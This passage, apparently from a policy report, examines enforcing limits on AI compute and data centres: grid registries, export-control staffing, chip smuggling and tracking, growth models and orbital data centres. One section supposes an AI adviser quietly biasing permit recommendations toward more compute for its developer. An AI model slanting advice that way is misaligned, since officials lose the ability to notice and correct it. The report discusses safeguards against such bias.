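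None of these points limits how many chips or robots either country may have or commits either country to declare what it owns, and a cap would need both the limit and the declarations.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which he thinks take about half now. This would cap one use of compute without requiring countries to divide a total. He roughly guesses that it would slow AI progress by 25 to 50%, and argues that it would also slow China somewhat because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones.

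## What does it take to enforce an allocation?

Requiring AI companies to devote 80% of their compute to customers, as Kokotajlo suggests, would achieve little unless someone could check how they used it and punish those who cheated. Every authority that allocates scarce resources has this problem. Its governance capacity has four parts: information about who has what, legal power to act, staff, and credible sanctions.

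| | Local planning board | PJM | US export-control office (BIS) | Future cap authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Good on the site, poor on the company behind it | A new registry, which depends on utilities' reports | Licence applications and tips, but little sight of chips after a sale | Members would have to declare their chips and let others check |
| Legal authority | Can refuse a site if state law allows | Can study new demand but not refuse it | Strong over shipments, uncertain over renting | None until governments sign a treaty and pass laws |
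| Staff | Often a handful, for every kind of building | Engineers, who are scarce | 299 enforcement posts in mid-2026 | Inspectors in many countries, none yet hired |
| Sanctions | Refusing or revoking permission | Removal from a study cycle, with suspension of service proposed | Fines, criminal charges, loss of export rights | Loss of permits, if the members agree |

Strength in one part of enforcement rarely makes up for weakness in another. Suppose a broker makes $20 million by diverting $100 million of chips. American law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the sale, or $200 million. If officials catch one such broker in twenty, the expected penalty is at most $10 million, so smuggling is still profitable. Congress could double the maximum fine, but many brokers could not pay it. Catching twice as many brokers would take more information and staff.

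### Which data centres are real?

By August 2026, developers had requested 1,066 GW of grid connections for American data centres, according to a Wood Mackenzie analysis described in TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?* That is about 83% of the capacity of the country's large power plants. Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to serving about 28% of the requested capacity.

Duplicate requests inflate forecasts because each utility sees only the requests it receives. A 1,000 MW campus with applications at three utilities adds 3,000 MW to the regional total. RTO Insider cites a former Google director's estimate that there could be five to ten times as many requests as data centres. PJM cut the utilities' figures only slightly in its 2025 forecast.

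PJM now counts a project due within three years only if the customer has signed a service or construction commitment, and it weights later projects by their chance of completion, Power Magazine reports. Since July, utilities have also had to ask large customers whether they have made the same request elsewhere. PJM hired an outside consultancy to assess data-centre demand for the first time, according to PJM Inside Lines.

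Discounting corrects the forecast of total demand better than it corrects where that demand will be. Suppose a developer requests 1,000 MW at each of five sites but will build on only one, and PJM gives each request a one-in-five chance. The forecast total is then correct, at 1,000 MW. But the forecast puts 200 MW at each of five substations, when one will need 1,000 MW and the other four will need nothing, so engineers can't use it to plan power lines.

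PJM's registry of large loads should help with this. FERC approved it on October 9, in the same order that rejected PJM's curtailment plan, and PJM started it three days later. Utilities must report customers that use 50 MW or more at a single site. Under PJM's August proposal, each entry would include the customer's location, opening date, peak demand, planned growth, backup generators and any new supply it brings, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. State regulators, utilities, FERC and the market monitor can see the entries confidentially, and PJM plans to publish totals.

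A registry is useful only if it is kept up to date. The Department of Energy told FERC in October that PJM should be able to track continuously whether a project opens, shrinks, is delayed or is cancelled, Howland reports. PJM also needs to know who is behind each project, because requests from two shell companies can look unrelated even if they have the same owner. Texas used to let applicants name only an affiliate, but its audit now requires them to disclose the ultimate owner, according to Reuters' *Texas' halt on powering data centers reflects US reckoning over 'ghost' demand*.

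Asking for money is a cruder but quick way to get the same information. Exelon, which owns utilities in Chicago and several eastern cities, began requiring large customers to post credit and promise minimum payments. Its estimate of highly probable data-centre demand fell from 18 GW to about 11 GW in roughly six months. Pennsylvania can also learn from its permit files, since developers have proposed more than 100 data centres there but applied for permits for only 20.

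### Information without authority

PJM can now track its large customers better than it can control them. In March, FERC refused to let PJM turn such customers away. It noted that reliability standards require PJM to work out how much capacity the region needs and to identify shortfalls, but not to fix them, according to RTO Insider. PJM holds the registry of large customers, but 13 states and Washington, D.C. have the authority to act on it. States could use it to decide which data centres lose power first, as the American Public Power Association explains.

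PJM's November proposal to FERC would use the registry to set a baseline for each existing large customer and require PJM to study any increase above it, Holland & Knight report. A data centre could then no longer grow from 200 MW to 600 MW on an old connection without a check that the transmission lines can carry the extra load. The power is modest, but it fits the federal authority over transmission studies that FERC claimed in June, so it has a better chance than the plan to cut off new data centres first.

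### Too few people

BIS had 585 funded posts in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, but only some of these staff investigate violations. GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS head Kessler (2026) told a House committee in July that enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked Congress to increase enforcement posts from 299 to 669 and the number of enforcement officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. The whole bureau would have 1,077 posts and $450 million, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

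Twenty-five people abroad is very few to cover every controlled product, not only chips, even allowing for agency heads' tendency to describe their staff as overworked when they ask for money. The November rule on renting chips gives BIS many more foreign data centres to watch.

FERC had about 1,560 full-time staff in fiscal 2024, according to S&P Global. Landry reports in *FERC Chairman 'hopeful' Congress can reach deal before FERC operations impacted* that voluntary departures had shrunk the workforce by 11% in 2025 as of October. Eight months later, FERC opened the six proceedings on large customers, on top of its work on pipelines, dams and power markets. The departures save taxpayers nothing, because FERC recovers its full costs from the companies it regulates, according to its *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025).

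State utility commissions and local planning offices vary too much in size for an average to be useful, but some of their new work is easy to measure. The Texas utility commission and the grid operator have to audit a queue of 474 GW. If the average request is 500 MW, they must determine the owner, water use, tax incentives and plans for on-site power for each of nearly 950 projects.

Suppose a county has two planners, each with 1,500 hours a year for casework, and a proper review of a data centre takes 400 hours. They could review seven applications a year if they did no other casework, such as applications to build houses. It is sensible for the county to charge applicants for outside experts, but those experts may also work for developers.

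More money doesn't always produce more staff. Chelle Izzi of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric said the company can't hire transmission planners fast enough because too few people anywhere have the skill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand* (2026). A regulator that hires a planner may be taking one from the utility whose studies the planner will check.

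### Penalties that work, and penalties nobody will use

Removing a project from the queue is the easiest sanction to apply, because the authority only has to stop processing the application. PJM received 811 proposals for power plants in its latest study cycle, and 715 remained after it checked technical information, deposits and control of the site. The nuclear company Oklo filed a complaint asking FERC to have PJM reinstate Oklo's 750 MW Virginia project, and FERC rejected it in September. Oklo said that missing the cycle would delay the project by at least 18 months (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*). Such a delay could easily cost a developer more than its deposit.

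This sanction works only if the authority refuses most requests for extra time. A developer who misses a milestone usually has a plausible excuse, such as a late transformer, and each exception makes the next one harder to refuse. The authority could allow one fixed extension for delays outside the developer's control and then cancel the place automatically.

Deposits and collateral can be too large as well as too small. For its special purchase of new capacity, PJM wanted electricity suppliers to post $1.5 million for each megawatt they had to pay for. At the price ceiling of $555 per megawatt-day, that is more than seven years of payments. FERC thought PJM had not justified the figure, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*. A large utility could post that much, but a small supplier might have to leave the market. Power plants that win contracts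 and then open late would also pay for the missing capacity. That penalty is better targeted because it falls on the plants that missed their commitments.

Disconnection is far more severe. PJM's proposed 120-day suspension for flexible customers that fail to reduce their demand would waste about $2.6 billion at the gigawatt data centre in Epoch AI's model. That should make operators careful, but officials may hesitate to suspend a site that also hosts a hospital's records. Elinor Ostrom's advice to start with small penalties applies here. A fine for the first failure would deter operators less than suspension, but PJM would be more likely to impose it.

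BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, compared with $16 million in 2024. Its recent cases include a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment and a $95 million penalty on Cadence, which sells chip-design software. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). He may be right, since the Applied Materials settlement alone would cover most of the $301 million that BIS wants for enforcement next year. But an office that justifies its budget by its fines has a reason to pursue rich American companies ahead of smugglers, who mostly can't pay.

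### Finding the chips

Smuggling is large enough to matter. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the scale of smuggling. Three people were indicted for allegedly diverting servers through Southeast Asia, in what Kessler called a "multi-billion dollar scheme". At about $40,000 for an H100, $2 billion would buy up to 50,000 chips, as many as the diffusion rule would have allowed most countries over three years.

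Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the task of tracking chips into following new ones from the factory, supervising known data centres, and finding hidden data centres. They think strict controls could handle new chips and known sites, because a few companies make nearly all the chips and inspectors can cut the power to a building. They consider only whether this is technically possible, leaving out law, cost and national pride.

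Hidden sites are the main gap in enforcement. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Some of the other 4.5 million belong to known smaller companies or to owners in China, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has found the buildings that hold about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large buildings.

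Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 MW, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings. The November export rule applies to data centres that rent about 760 H100s to Chinese companies, and that many chips need less than 1 MW. BIS therefore cannot enforce the rule by satellite and has to rely on sales records, customers' paperwork and informants.

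Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 monitoring and enforcement methods by how close they are to use. These are some of the main ones:

| Method | State in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Usable now | Leave out privately owned chips and work split among providers |
| Electricity meters and heat images | Usable now for large sites | Cannot distinguish AI from other heavy computing |
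| Software that recognises AI training | Usable now with cooperative operators | No systematic tests against operators who cheat |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Close to use | A customer can spread its work over several companies |
| Tamper-resistant counters inside chips | Research | Up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely |

Software for recognising AI training has reached 95% accuracy, but most of its alarms can be false when few jobs are forbidden. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 computing jobs, 20 of them forbidden, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 19 forbidden jobs and 49 permitted ones. Inspectors could use these flags to choose which jobs to investigate, but not as proof of a violation.

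Chips can also help to prove where they are. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply reaches a trusted server within 10 milliseconds of the server contacting it, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was not in Beijing, but not which side of the Malaysian border it was on. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Smugglers would presumably not install it. A chip that never goes online can't respond either, though the missing reply might prompt an inspection.

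Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. Counters inside chips would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, so work that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034, while Plan A's permits appear by 2033. Ansari suggests designing chips to reveal tampering, since no chip can resist every attack by a government. International nuclear inspectors work to the same standard.

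### Can a state that builds fast also audit well?

Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that state capacity is specific to particular tasks. He disputes the assumption, common to many plans, that governments will find the capacity they need once they are frightened enough. China is good at financing infrastructure, directing companies, and allocating land and power, but it is much less suited to independent audits, honest disclosure of military work, and limits on the ruling party that foreigners can trust. The United States has strong courts and private experts but finds it harder to direct companies and construction. Friedman thinks Plan A credits each country with the other's strengths.

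The evidence on allocation mostly supports Friedman. China built data centres quickly and left many of them idle, and its government may not know where all its chips are. American regulators publish their orders and defend them in court, but in PJM they can't agree on who should lose power first. Friedman concedes that outside experts could supply missing technical knowledge, but says they couldn't supply legal authority or the power to enforce.

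Capacity can grow, however. The War Production Board, with nearly 23,000 staff, learned to ration metal within about 18 months, after two earlier systems had failed. The war justified that effort, and the board was dividing metal within only one country. Friedman's argument is strongest against plans that require both countries to learn unfamiliar tasks in about three years while each watches the other for cheating.

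Astral Codex Ten replies that regulating chips would be fairly ordinary. The United States already requires manufacturers and pharmacies that handle addictive medicines such as Xanax to register, keep records and accept inspections. Chip factories and large data centres should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them. Friedman accepts that these facilities are easier to observe than software development.

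This is a good answer on information about large sites, but the comparison with medicines also shows that having information does not ensure enforcement. American drug distributors reported their opioid sales to a federal database for years, yet the government was slow to act on the figures while some small towns received far more pills than their residents could plausibly need. A domestic licensing system also doesn't have to persuade a rival government to accept its findings, as a worldwide cap would. The reply therefore works better for a national registry of large data centres, which the United States could start soon, than for a worldwide cap.

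### When the office favours its friends

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that bringing a 100 MW data centre forward by a year is worth about $540 million to its owner, so companies will spend heavily to influence the officials who can make that happen. Economists call it capture when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Capture can happen without bribes, because officials may hope for a job in the industry or hear from developers far more often than from households.

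Capture can begin with the data, because PJM relies on utilities to report future demand. Utilities earn a regulated return on what they build, so a high forecast can justify profitable investment. Exelon cut its estimate of likely data-centre demand by about 40% but left its $41 billion investment plan unchanged. It may have good reasons, such as replacing old equipment, but regulators should ask for them. PJM's outside consultant is a useful check if PJM publishes the findings and explains any departures from them.

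Companies have a say in writing the PJM rules that affect them. In July, FERC held a conference on PJM's governance, where participants discussed changes to voting, a stronger role for states and a more independent board. Commissioners wanted faster decisions but warned against blaming governance for every problem. Speed can conflict with independence because a small board decides faster than hundreds of members but is easier to lobby.

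Queues and auctions leave less room for favours than merit competitions do, but officials can still show favouritism during enforcement by extending one company's deadline and cancelling another's place. Authorities should therefore publish both awards and exceptions, with reasons, and let losing applicants appeal to someone outside the office that made the decision. Singapore's agencies could make their competitions easier to trust by publishing scores.

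### What the federal AI bills would add

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of them law, that would give the federal government more capacity to oversee advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

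- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

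These proposals would mostly add legal authority and sanctions, and they concern models more than sites, power or chips. They would not help PJM decide whom to cut off or help a county review an application. The SAFE AI Act would add the most information, because evaluators inside a company could see how it divides its computing between research and customers. Enforcing Kokotajlo's 80% rule would require this information.

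A new regulator would still have to compete for staff with AI companies and with BIS, which is in the same department. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the number of AI chips keeps doubling every nine months, there will be four times as many by then.

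## What changes when AI directs much of the building?

The strain that an AI-directed economy would put on planning offices and grid operators depends on how fast it grew. Some researchers expect physical output to double about once a year, while some economists expect AI to make little difference for decades.

### The industrial explosion

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect three stages:

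1. **AI-directed human labour.** AI systems plan the work and coach people through phones or other sensors, but people still do the physical tasks.
2. **Robot factories.** Robots and other machines replace human workers, including the workers who make robots.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Tiny machines build larger structures and copy themselves quickly, because small things take less time to build.

The first stage needs no new machines, so it could start earliest. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They multiply three rough factors to get this estimate. The best workers in a firm produce up to twice as much as the average, and AI coaching could bring most people close to that level. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average, and AI could plan as well as they do. The number of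 manual workers could also double as AI takes over office jobs. The product is 12, which they round to 10.

This estimate is probably too high. Some firms lead because they have better workers, so multiplying the two factors counts part of the gain twice. Other firms lead because they have better machines, which coaching can't supply. Builders who work ten times as fast also need roughly ten times as much steel and as many transformers. But even a threefold rise in a few years would be extraordinary. A tenfold rise over three years would mean doubling every 11 months, so permit offices could face very fast growth before robots did much of the work.

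Davidson and Hadshar estimate that in the second stage the number of robots would at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. American factories produce goods each year worth about half as much as their equipment, so in principle they could replace that equipment in two years, and good AI management could shorten that. However, the note's appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years", which is not quite consistent with doubling in about a year. For the third stage, they suggest a doubling time of days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies and rats, but this is too speculative to use in planning a power grid.

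### What the input-output tables suggest

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. He replaces the workers with robots and chips, keeps the production methods of 2017, and looks for the mix of industries that would grow fastest if they reinvested everything. In that mix, each industry's output has to cover three uses:

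x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where:

- x is the list of outputs.
- A is what each industry uses up per dollar of output.
- D is the spending needed to replace worn-out equipment, per dollar of output.
- B is the equipment needed per dollar of output.
- g is the growth rate.

Suppose an economy has only one industry, which makes machines. Out of each dollar of output, it uses up 40 cents of its own products and spends 10 cents replacing old equipment, leaving 50 cents for expansion. If it needs 85 cents of equipment to produce a dollar of output a year, the growth rate g is 0.50/0.85, or 0.59 per year, and output doubles in 1.2 years.

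Binder's technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, gets the same rate for the real tables after allowing for costlier mining and short construction delays, with factories running almost continuously. If people consume part of the output instead of reinvesting it all, doubling takes about 2.2 years.

Today's economy could not start at that speed because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. The more useful estimate for grid planners comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, in which energy output takes roughly four to five years to double the first time and about half as long to double again.

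### Why growth might stay slow

Many economists doubt all of this because of "weak links", tasks that hold back everything that depends on them. If AI does 95 days of a 100-day job instantly, the other five days still limit the speed-up to 20 times. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a paper by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

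Binder replies that workers freed from automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. If people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. This argument works for tasks that go faster with more people, such as wiring a building, but not for a public comment period that lasts 60 days however many people are available.

Economic models alone cannot settle the dispute. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds that if even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, people remain necessary, even with unlimited compute. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) instead models an economy that accumulates data, automates every task and grows without limit in finite time. The disagreement is mostly about whether machines will learn the last tasks. Binder himself says that current AI systems are not close to doing all human cognitive work,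 and that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen.

Chip production may also limit how fast building can go. One reader of Binder's series doubted that factories could double their output of advanced chips every year. Binder thinks they could, because chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs. The memory shortage supports the reader's doubt, at least for the first few years.

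Waiting for approval could also slow growth. In Binder's transition model, an economy that reinvests half its output takes 2.6 years to complete its first doubling of energy output if new equipment works at once, 4.3 years if equipment takes half a year to enter service, and 5.8 years if it takes a full year. Binder counts construction time from groundbreaking, so any wait for a permit is additional. A developer that has not yet spent much money loses less from such a wait, but only if it can apply years ahead.

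### When approval takes four years

If demand doubles every D years and approval takes T years, demand grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) while the developer waits. The table shows how many times larger demand would be when the project opened, assuming construction took no extra time.

| Approval time | Demand doubles every year | Every two years | Every four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
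| 4 years | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 years | 256 | 16 | 4 |

Part of this mismatch already exists. The number of AI chips doubles about every nine months. At that rate, there would be about 40 times as many after four years.

**Queues** would grow quickly. Suppose an office can review 100 applications a year and receives 100 in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. After four years it will have finished 400 of the 1,500 applications, and the other 1,100 will take 11 more years. A company that needs 100 MW today might honestly request 1,600 MW for a site opening in four years, and the utility could not easily tell the company from a speculator.

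**Forecasts** would become very sensitive to small errors. If demand doubled every 12 months but a planner assumed 15, the planner would prepare for a ninefold increase over four years instead of a sixteenfold one. Preparing for sixteenfold growth that never came would be just as serious a mistake, because customers would pay for the unused power lines for decades.

**Environmental reviews** would be out of date by the time they were finished, because the places they describe would have changed. Suppose a river can spare 100 million litres a day, existing users take 20 million, and a proposed data centre would take 5 million. The river has enough water for the project today, but if everyone else's use doubles each year, they will want 320 million litres a day by the time a four-year review ends. Reviewers would do better to limit total withdrawals from the river first and then decide how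 to divide the water.

**Elections** would be too infrequent to control construction. The economy could grow 16-fold during a governor's four-year term. Votes held after construction had begun, as in Harwood, would become far more common. Pausing growth for one year would leave the economy half the size it would otherwise have been, so a governor would face enormous pressure to end the pause early.

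### How much faster can AI make the offices?

The best measurements come from environmental review. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, is developing tools called PermitAI. Its researchers tested how well AI agents draft sections of the long reports that federal agencies write before approving major projects. Nineteen experts judged that the agents could save as much as one to five hours on a subsection, or up to roughly 15% of drafting time, according to slides from the Department of Energy. Anurag Acharya, who led the research, says in a news release from PNNL (2026) that the systems still need human oversight.

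This modest gain was measured on a benchmark, not in finished reviews. If drafting took one year of a four-year review, a 15% saving would shorten the whole process by about eight weeks. Even if AI cut 15% from every part of the work, the office in the queue example would still have almost nine years of applications waiting after the fourth year. Better models should save more time, but they will also help developers write applications and opponents write objections, so an office that drafts faster could still fall behind.

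AI may help more with grid studies, in which engineers rerun similar simulations whenever an applicant withdraws. Software could prepare the simulations and check the results while engineers concentrated on unusual cases. Load forecasting is harder to improve this way because a better model can't recover facts that a developer has kept secret.

PermitAI also includes tools for processing public comments, as the Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI Is Entering Federal Permitting* explains. The centre sees some benefits but wants public oversight, which is reasonable because a tool that sorts 10,000 comments into 12 themes influences which objections an official will read. Sheridan argues in *The Work Before the Work* that agencies can easily see where AI saves time but need a framework for deciding where to trust it.

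### Who decides when the adviser is an AI?

A county planner who can complete three or four data-centre reviews a year might, if AI wrote them, sign 300 and spend five hours on each. She would still be the legal decision-maker, but she would have little chance of finding a mistake the AI had not pointed out. In an interview about the gradual loss of human control, David Duvenaud compares this kind of change to the history of kings who lost absolute power and became figureheads.

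The problem is worse when an AI advises on how much compute AI should get. The adviser's developer probably wants more compute, and the adviser may have learned to favour it too. If an AI recommended 10% more growth in capacity each year than well-informed officials would choose, the difference would be hard to notice in a single year. Compounded over ten years, it would leave total capacity at about 2.6 times what the officials wanted.

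On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2025, Davidson proposed that governments and companies hand work to AI systems that follow the law and report suspicious activity to several powerful people, instead of systems that obey one leader. In a permit office, the AI might report to the legislature and an independent auditor as well as to the governor. This would make it harder for the governor to secretly favour a friend's project. It would help less with a bias the AI had learned in training, because the auditor might see nothing suspicious.

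Officials could ask models from competing companies for advice, to help expose any model that favoured its own developer. But all these companies benefit from more compute, so their models might share a more important bias towards expanding it. It would be safer for elected officials to set the total themselves and use AI only to rank applications within it. Staff could also decide a random sample of cases without AI advice and compare the results.

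These safeguards depend on governments wanting to keep people in charge. Binder warns that a state with an automated economy would need its citizens less as taxpayers and soldiers, so its rulers would have less reason to listen to them. He compares such a state to one that lives on oil revenue.

### Would permissive or authoritarian states win?

Binder argues that if one state restricts robots, companies will build in a more permissive one nearby, which will collect the windfall. If output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage, and whether they could lose the race to advanced AI but still dominate industry.

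Such governments can override local objections and force people to consume less. In Binder's model, two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first has about twice the production of the second after two years.

So far there is little sign of this advantage in data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that new data centres open almost as quickly in the United States as in the United Arab Emirates, even though elected councils and courts can stop American projects. Many of China's data centres have stood idle. Investors in the United States can also usually sue if a government breaks a contract.

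Legal protection is worth a lot to an investor who needs years to recover the cost of a data centre. If there is a 3% chance each year that a government will seize the data centre, the owner can expect to lose about 17% of what it would have earned over 12 years. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay reduces a project's value by only about 5%. On these numbers, an investor should accept a few years' delay to build in a country that respects property rights.

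The reply weakens as growth speeds up, however. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks. An investor who recovers the money that fast has little reason to worry about having assets seized five years later, and a government that owns the robots needs no outside investors. Rule of law could therefore attract capital to democracies now but lose much of its economic advantage later.

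Binder also thinks a worldwide limit would be unstable, because some country would always be tempted to allow the robots. For now, permissive governments need chips from a few suppliers that the United States can control. That control would last only until other countries could build their own chip factories.

### Data centres in orbit

Companies can also try to avoid planning boards by putting data centres in orbit. On January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to operate up to one million solar-powered satellites as data centres. The FCC approved the plan, called Starmind, on November 25. About 17,000 satellites operate today, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*.

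One federal agency, the FCC, took ten months to approve SpaceX's plan for a million data center satellites. The first design carries 120 kilowatts of computing equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. A million satellites of that design would carry 120 GW, about as much capacity as Rystad Energy expects American developers to add on the ground from 2027 to 2030.

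The approval covers radio links only for backup and emergency use, and SpaceX must submit more documents before it deploys satellites outside the debris conditions the FCC has already accepted. Two of SpaceX's competitors, Amazon and the satellite company Viasat, had asked the FCC to refuse, as had the American Astronomical Society. Objections included the risks of collisions and falling debris, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

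*FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the FCC treated effects on astronomy and the environment as outside its jurisdiction. Astronomers replied that no other licensing agency can take their concerns into account. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches, but it has proposed waiving requirements under 13 environmental and natural-resource laws for some launches, according to Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026).

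Eight weeks before the approval, SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026) reported that the FCC had also voted to exempt satellite licences from environmental review. When the FCC proposed the change in 2025, it argued that the effects of space operations occur entirely outside US jurisdiction, according to Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Satellite Operators Urge FCC to Exempt Them From NEPA Review* reports that seventeen state attorneys general opposed an exemption. The FCC's argument is weak because debris can fall on American soil and the satellites would be visible from the ground there.

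Supporters of the exemption fairly complain that companies can use these reviews to delay their rivals. According to Pirate Wires, Viasat asked the FCC in 2020 for an environmental review of SpaceX's plan to lower the orbits of its internet satellites. But the FCC could have limited competitors' power to cause delay and still examined the combined effect of a million satellites.

Putting data centers in orbit would not remove the shortage of chips either. The IEA estimates the world's output of AI servers at 25 GW a year, so filling all the satellites would take almost five years of production. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026) calls the plan unproven. Google launched a test satellite in October with only four AI chips.

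SpaceX told investors that it might begin deployment in 2028, but the FCC requires only one working satellite by November 2033. One satellite carries about as much computing equipment as a large rack on the ground, so meeting the first deadline would show little about whether SpaceX is ready. SpaceX must then deploy a tenth of its million authorised satellites by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If it only just meets the 2038 deadline, it will have to launch nearly 700 a day for the last two years. The FCC could cancel the authorisation if SpaceX falls behind, but until then the company can keep the full authorisation after launching one satellite.
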